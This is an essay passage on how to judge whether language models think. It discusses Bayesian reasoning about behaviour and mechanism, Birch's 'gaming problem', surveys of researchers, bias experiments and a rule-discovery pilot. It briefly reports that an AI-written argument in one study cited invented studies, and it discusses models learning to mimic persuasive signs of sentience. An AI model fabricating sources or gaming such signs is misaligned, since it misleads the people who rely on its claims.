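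Gilestro's reasoning about evidence is correct, but it applies in both directions. If nothing could reveal the property, no observation can show that a model lacks it, or that a model or a person has it. Dropping the property altogether depends on the razor. Many sceptics, though, have something detectable in mind. Clever Hans only appeared to calculate, and his inability showed when his questioners moved out of sight. Gottlieb and colleagues would look for sentence-like structure inside the network. Gilestro accepts this kind of scepticism because it specifies what evidence would count. He also limits his argument to intelligence and leaves consciousness open, so it doesn't refute someone who believes that thinking requires experience.

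### Mechanism and the prior

Gilestro uses Bayes' rule to revise Turing's test. The original test ignores mechanism, which he thinks was sensible in 1950, when nobody could predict how an intelligent machine would work. Researchers can now look inside models, and he worries that people will bring up mechanism only when they want to resist the behavioural evidence. He therefore proposes basing the likelihood on behaviour and the prior on evidence about mechanism, which includes the model's architecture and training, what researchers find inside it, and how it typically fails.

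Later in the same paper he writes a formula that puts behaviour and mechanism together in the likelihood. The two versions are compatible if one is careful. Let I stand for the claim that the system is intelligent, M for the evidence about its mechanism and B for its behaviour. Then:

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B | I, M) × P(M | I) × P(I)

Here P(I | B, M) means the probability of I given B and M, and ∝ means "is proportional to". One makes the same calculation for a system that isn't intelligent and compares the results. The last two terms give the belief someone should hold after learning about the mechanism, and this belief can serve as the prior when the answer comes in. But the first term still contains M, because knowledge of the mechanism also affects how surprising the answer is, so that knowledge can't go into the prior alone.

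Ruth would count the same evidence twice if she updated on both a model's circuit and the answer that the circuit guarantees. Suppose that a system solves the diamond puzzle if, and only if, it contains a circuit for such equations, so that 80 per cent of thinkers and 4 per cent of non-thinkers have one. If researchers find the circuit before anyone sets the puzzle, Ruth's probability that the model thinks rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. It should stay there when the model answers 4, because any system with the circuit would give that answer. If she multiplied her odds by 20 again for the answer, she would wrongly reach 29 per cent.

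Gilestro has a thought experiment about how much a model's origins should count. He imagines that the same model had arrived as a black box on an extraterrestrial probe, with the same behaviour and internal representations, and that nobody knew how it was made. He expects that many readers would give it a higher prior than they give the actual model, though he cites no survey. He still calls origins real evidence, but asks how much they can show once people know a lot about what a system does and how it works.

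The thought experiment is most useful for checking one's own figures. Someone who treats the two cases differently should be able to say which figure has changed. Ruth might raise her prior because a civilisation that can send probes between stars might also be able to build thinking machines. Omar might lower his 70 per cent because he no longer knows that the model learned from human writing, which contains many worked equations. Both reasons are legitimate, but the box would answer in fluent English and know a great deal about human history. Investigators would soon suspect that its makers had collected our texts, and Omar's figure should then go back up. If the probe's model still seems more like a thinker to him, the remaining difference may come from its exotic origin.

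### Signs that a model can learn from people

Omar's concern about human writing resembles what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem, though Birch is concerned with sentience rather than thought. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he warns that an AI system or its designer may learn, explicitly or implicitly, which signs people use as criteria for sentience, and that the system may then show those signs for that reason alone. In a 2023 article with Kristin Andrews on YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, he explains that non-sentient systems can draw on human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

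Birch advises discounting signs that we have reason to think a system has gamed. In Bayesian terms, gaming makes a system more likely to show a sign even if it lacks the property the sign is meant to indicate, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. It would be astonishing if a stone said "that hurts", but the same words from a model trained on millions of human conversations are very weak evidence of pain, because the model would probably have learned to write them whether or not it felt any.

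Some signs of thinking are easier to copy than others. A model can pick up phrases such as "hmm" and "let me check that" from people who were thinking when they wrote them, so these phrases are weak evidence that the model is thinking. A correct answer to a new puzzle is harder to pick up because there is no human answer to copy. But developers who know that diamond puzzles impress people can still game the test by training a model on a million of them, so that it learns methods for solving them.

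Birch proposes looking for deeper signs of sentience in how a system computes. Theories of consciousness describe certain kinds of internal organisation, such as a global workspace. If a system has learned to recreate this kind of organisation without its designers building it in, Birch would treat it as a candidate for sentience, meaning that its sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. Internal signs are harder to copy from human writing, since people's descriptions of their thinking don't show how their brains carry it out. For arithmetic, the equivalent would be evidence that a model forms and uses intermediate results that it never writes down, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Omar could reasonably give this more weight than another correct answer, unless he thinks a non-thinker would be just as likely to work that way.

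## Why people set the bar in different places

Ruth and Omar disagree about how often a non-thinker would solve the diamond puzzle, but they mean the same thing by "thinks". Many people who argue about language models mean different things by the word, and some of their arguments end once each side defines it.

### Arguments about a word

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question of whether machines can think was of little interest. In *The threats to computing science*, an address he gave in Texas in 1984, he called it "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". People who agree on what a submarine does can still disagree about whether to call it swimming, and studying submarines won't settle the matter because they disagree only about an English word.

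Dijkstra made the remark in passing, while complaining that Turing and other founders had left computer scientists confused about what their subject was. He gave no argument that disputes about thinking machines are only about a word, so each dispute needs its own check. A simple one is to ban the word "thinking" and see whether the two sides still disagree.

Suppose Ana says that a model thought about the diamond puzzle, and Ben says it didn't. They then restate their claims without the words "think", "reason" and "understand". Ana says that the model took the rule from the question, worked out that 4x = 16 and got x = 4. Ben says that the model felt nothing while it produced the answer. Both claims could be true, so Ana and Ben may disagree only about what "think" means.

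Other disagreements remain after the ban. Ben might say that the model picked the only whole number that fits. He and Ana would then expect different results when someone changes the minus in the rule to a plus. If he says that the model never computed a 16, researchers can look for that number inside the network. If he says, as Searle would, that the model's symbols aren't about numbers, further experiments may not help, but he and Ana still disagree about what gives a symbol its meaning. The comparison with submarines is misleading in these cases because engineers know exactly how a submarine moves but not how a large model solves a puzzle.

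People also draw practical conclusions from saying that a model thinks. Someone who wants to rely on the model's algebra needs to know whether Ana's claim is true, while someone who worries about mistreating the model should care more about Ben's. They can work out which claim matters for their decision without settling which one counts as thinking.

Banning the word also stops people from switching between meanings. LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting" for benefiting from the everyday associations of a word such as "reasoning", then retreating to its technical sense when challenged. They don't claim that speakers always intend to mislead. Sceptics can make the same switch with "just predicts the next token", which may describe how developers trained a model or mean that the model can't reason.

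### What researchers and the public require

A poll can show what people require of a thinking machine and whether they believe current machines have it, though Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. Højer, who led the survey, has also argued that language models don't reason. The respondents chose which abilities were relevant to their idea of intelligence, and which of those abilities they thought current language models lacked.

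| Ability | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Højer and colleagues defined problem solving as solving specific problems in a familiar domain, and generalisation as handling new types of data and situations. The gap between 32 and 54 per cent suggests that many respondents would have accepted that a model can do ordinary arithmetic, but not that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. For them, a puzzle with new rules would have been better evidence than one with new numbers.

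Of respondents, 29 per cent agreed that current models were intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected future systems based on similar technology to be. About 56 per cent of students and 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers called the models intelligent, compared with 23 per cent of senior researchers. Yet people at different career stages chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so they apparently disagreed less about what it requires than about whether the models had it. Some of the disagreement may still be about words, since two people who both require "reasoning" can have different standards for it.

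Respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology, about 16 per cent of the total, were more likely to call the models intelligent. Those who studied how technology and society affect each other were more likely to strongly disagree that the models were intelligent. People who expect machines to be intelligent may choose to build them, or building them may make people more willing to call them intelligent. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

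Højer and colleagues asked about intelligence, not thinking, and a person can believe a system has one without the other. Their respondents were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, before models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad or learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, so the 29 per cent figure is a poor guide to what researchers believe now. Opinion had already shifted since 2022, when researchers in another survey split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. In the later survey, only about a third said that models lacked understanding, although the questions were different.

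The public was also doubtful. For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities, some of them AI systems. They rated the AI systems low to moderate on agency (abilities such as planning and acting), between inanimate objects and ants. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. But they were more willing to say that AI systems can do right or wrong, so they were not simply applying one judgment about whether machines have minds.

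Ants appear in both surveys. In Højer and colleagues' survey, more respondents attributed intelligence to ants than to language models, and fewer still attributed it to amoebas. Ants can't solve the diamond puzzle, so people who rank them above language models can't be judging by performance on puzzles. They may be impressed that ants find food and look after themselves, or they may find it easier to believe that an animal has a mind.

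### Experiments on judges

Experiments can test what makes people move the bar. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin suspected that people feel threatened when machines match human abilities, and respond by changing their idea of what makes humans special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their test. They listed twenty human traits, ten of which AI seemed to share, such as doing computations and using logic. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and feeling love. A group of 200 people confirmed the division by rating how capable humans and AI were of each.

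Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people rate how essential each trait was to being human. Half first read an article about advances in AI, and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. In a later experiment, just mentioning that AI was improving had the same effect.

Contrary to Santoro and Monin's prediction, people who had read about AI didn't rate logic and the other traits humans share with it as less essential to being human. This counts against the idea that people stop valuing an ability once a machine has it. Instead, they gave more weight to traits that machines seemed to lack. If they do the same when they decide what thinking requires, every advance in AI will raise the bar. But Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what is essential to thinking. Someone can consider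 love essential to being human without believing it is needed to solve an equation.

The effect may also wear off. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will eventually get used to advances in AI and stop revising their idea of what it means to be human. They ran their experiments before most people used a chatbot every day.

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied judgements of reasoning more directly in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*. They asked participants to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person, without telling them which was which. One group was taught some logic first.

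| Group | AI's text | Person's text |
|---|---|---|
| With instruction in logic | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Without instruction | 3.56 | 4.20 |

The difference was clearly significant only in the group without instruction. Participants often gave one-sided reasons for their ratings and contradicted each other about the same text. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, while those who preferred the person's text complained that the AI's lacked evidence. The AI had invented the studies it cited. People who rated the AI's text lower were also more likely to say that AI is weak at logic and analysis. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI influence how they rate its arguments.

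That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. In the first part, participants gave their opinions of AI writing after reading the texts, so a poor impression of the text could have caused the poor opinion of AI. About 90 per cent of participants also worked out which text was the AI's, and because there was only one pair of texts, the human writer may simply have argued better. A stronger experiment would show everyone the same solution to the diamond puzzle and tell half of them, chosen at random, that a pupil wrote it and the rest that a language model did. Any difference in how they rated the writer's reasoning would then come from the label. Showing that the difference was a mistake would take a further argument, since background knowledge about pupils and models is relevant evidence.

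### Cause and effect

People who follow AI have long noticed that once a machine can do something, others tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Gilestro quotes a saying associated with the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People usually call this tendency the AI effect, although Santoro and Monin use the name for their own finding.

Turing offered an explanation in 1948, when machines had few achievements. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) draws attention to a report from that year in which he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent, while another might not because they had found out the rules of its behaviour.

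Turing returned to the idea in the BBC discussion in which he declined to define thinking. He recorded it on 10 January 1952 with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing said that as soon as people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they no longer regard it as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

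This describes people's reaction well, but the reaction is often unreasonable. A full account of what the pupil's neurons did would explain how she thought about the diamond puzzle, not show that she didn't. If seeing the causes ruled out thinking, we could say that people think only because we don't know enough about brains.

Learning how something works can be a good reason to change one's mind about whether it thinks, depending on what one learns. When Pfungst explained how the horse Clever Hans got his answers, he showed that the questioner was doing the arithmetic. An explanation of a pupil's brain would show that she was doing it herself. The existence of circuits in a language model isn't evidence either way, but it matters whether they work out 4x = 16 or pick the only whole number that fits.

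Proudfoot thinks Turing was making a stronger claim, that how people respond to a thing is part of what makes it intelligent. On one theory of colour, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. Similarly, on Proudfoot's reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game that allows questions on almost any subject. This would explain why Turing tested whether a machine could fool an interrogator instead of setting it a list of tasks. An average interrogator is not an expert on machines, so it wouldn't matter if an expert saw only donkey-work.

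This account fits Turing's words well, but it is hard to accept as an account of thinking, because experts sometimes notice what average judges miss. Most people who watched Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums, were wrongly impressed. An open conversation is much harder to fake than a horse's sums, but a judge who knows nothing about machines can still be fooled in ways an expert would recognise.

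### Moving the goalposts

Gilestro accuses many sceptics of moving the goalposts. He points out that people treated chess, Go, professional exams and mathematical olympiads as signs of intelligence until machines succeeded at them. But people also stop relying on a test when they learn that it was a poor one, and an observer may be unable to distinguish this from moving the goalposts.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Before that, it was reasonable to suppose that only something that thought about chess could win. People who then decided that chess was weaker evidence of thinking than they had believed were responding to a discovery about how a machine can win. They raised their estimate of how often a non-thinker succeeds.

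Someone might likewise stop using the diamond puzzle as a test because a short program can solve it. That is a fair reason, and it would have been just as good before any language model solved the puzzle. But someone who drops the puzzle on the grounds that a language model solved it and language models don't think is assuming what the puzzle was meant to test. People who responded to the Riemann proof by asking for a readable one have a stronger case if they had already asked the same of proofs by people.

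Critics can be accused of moving the goalposts only if they held the earlier standard themselves. If one critic said in 1990 that chess required thought and a different critic said in 2000 that it didn't, neither changed their standard. Gilestro reports that GPT-4.5, suitably prompted, did well enough in a controlled three-player version of Turing's game to pass for human. Block had already rejected the conversation test as a definition of intelligence in 1981, so the accusation doesn't apply to him. Gilestro acknowledges that many philosophers had also rejected it. His complaint is about people who accepted the test and then, after models passed it, redescribed it as a test of deception or fluency.

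People who believe that models reason can also protect their view, by blaming the test whenever a model fails. Sometimes the test is at fault. Lawsen complained that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and anyone can check that without first deciding whether models reason. OpenAI tested its own excuse for a poor score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the two settings it blamed. An excuse that nobody can check in this way gives no reason to disregard the failure.

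### Naming the evidence in advance

Gilestro proposes a "concession test" to separate reasonable scepticism from unreasonable scepticism. He asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or surpass human experts at solving new problems, predicting their own mistakes and much else. Sceptics must then say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer has to name measurable evidence that would also count if it came from a person or an animal. They have to fix that evidence in advance and agree to change their verdict if it appears.

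A sceptic might accept that a model thinks "when it really understands numbers", but that standard is too vague to measure. "When it never makes a mistake" is measurable, but pupils make mistakes and still think. A better standard might be that the model has to work out 90 of 100 new rules from examples in which + and − have unfamiliar meanings. The model would have no calculator, and a program would choose the rules after the model's training had ended. A sceptic who sets this standard can still reject every result so far, but has said what evidence would change their mind.

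The requirement to treat candidates equally predates computers. Gilestro tells the story of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry as a teenager. In 1772 printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written it. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Nobody routinely examined white poets this way. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and he didn't say what she would have had to write to change his mind.

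Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the structure of the arguments, and that nothing in the debate about models compares to the wrong done to enslaved people. The comparison is also limited as evidence because Wheatley was human, which was already an overwhelming reason to believe that she could think. Jefferson's mistake shows how someone who has already made up their mind can dismiss good evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone is making the same mistake about a machine.

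Gilestro mostly puts his question to sceptics, but he also suggests asking which failures would justify crediting a model with less intelligence. A believer could answer that a model isn't working out diamond puzzles if its accuracy drops to chance when the minus becomes a plus.

One way to judge the views in this debate is by whether their holders say what evidence would change their minds. Gottlieb and colleagues largely pass, because they say what they would look for inside a network. Searle fails, because he never says how to detect the special powers of brains. Someone who holds the denial view can still pass, since the evidence they name need not be arithmetic. A follower of Wittgenstein, for instance, could name a long record of giving and accepting corrections. Undecided people can pass too, if they say exactly what they are unsure about and what would sway them. Gilestro objects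 only to agnostics who stay undecided whatever happens.

His test is too demanding in one respect. A juror can't list beforehand every combination of evidence that would prove guilt, and it would be strange to call her closed-minded for that. It is fairer to ask sceptics to name a result that would make them noticeably less confident than one that would fully convince them. Publishing a test in advance also lets developers train for it, which is why the example above has a program set the rules.

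### A sceptic and a number game

In an online discussion with an organiser of a planned experiment on whether models can discover rules, one sceptic was sure that current AI wasn't intelligent but, when asked, couldn't name a test that would prove otherwise. Earlier critics had proposed tests, such as chess, that later looked foolish. The sceptic was reluctant to repeat their mistake or to promise how to react to future evidence.

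That answer fails Gilestro's test, but the sceptic did describe what would be more convincing. One could train a model only on numbers and addition, explain multiplication to it in terms of addition, and ask it to solve difficult multiplications. If it succeeded, one could explain division in terms of multiplication, and continue for as long as it kept succeeding. Success would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof.

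The organiser replied that nobody could keep multiplication out of a leading model's training data, and asked whether an invented operation would do instead. One suggestion was x # y = √(x − 2y), which makes 10 # 3 equal to 2. This is very like the diamond puzzle, and the sceptic found it less convincing because an arbitrary operation doesn't make sense of anything. A series of new operations would be much better evidence if each grew out of the last, as multiplication grows out of addition. This demand is measurable, and one could also make it of a pupil. So the sceptic came closer to passing than the first answer suggested.

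The organisers then ran a small pilot, which they describe in *Numberwang*. They adapted a well-known experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover a rule about lists of numbers. They chose ten rules of varying difficulty. In one, the numbers must increase. In another, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd one by 5n + 1, as in 12, 6, 3, 16, 8, 4. Each model saw three lists that fitted the rule. It could then propose five more lists at a time, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which fitted before giving a final answer.

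Of the eleven models tested, four found none of the ten rules, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Some of the failures, mainly by smaller models, were only formatting errors. More often, the models didn't try hard enough to prove themselves wrong. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the numbers go up by two and test 10, 12, 14, which fits. Testing 1, 2, 10 would show whether the rule is broader. The models were told to look for such tests, but often kept their first idea and added exceptions to it.

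People make this mistake too. Only about 20 per cent of Wason's subjects found his rule, which was the easiest of the ten in the pilot. But Wason deliberately gave them a misleading example, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The organisers had published their method in advance, yet they found the result ambiguous. Most of the models did badly, while the best two showed what *Numberwang* calls signs of life. Nobody had decided beforehand what a score of four out of ten would mean. For the full experiment, they planned to have a program invent small worlds of objects with made-up names and hidden laws that a model would have to discover by choosing its own experiments. They asked readers to state their current view, predict the outcome, and say whether they would change their mind if the prediction was wrong. They also asked anyone who said no how to improve the experiment.

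Even this would not have settled the argument between the organiser and the sceptic, because both expected models of the time to solve the easy problems and fail at the hard ones. They disagreed about what would happen later. The organiser thought the limits might be only a matter of scale, in which case bigger models should solve harder problems. The pilot's models are now about two years old, and newer ones do very well on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a player to discover hidden rules by experiment. This counts against anyone who believed that language models could never learn to do so, although developers have changed much more than the models' size.
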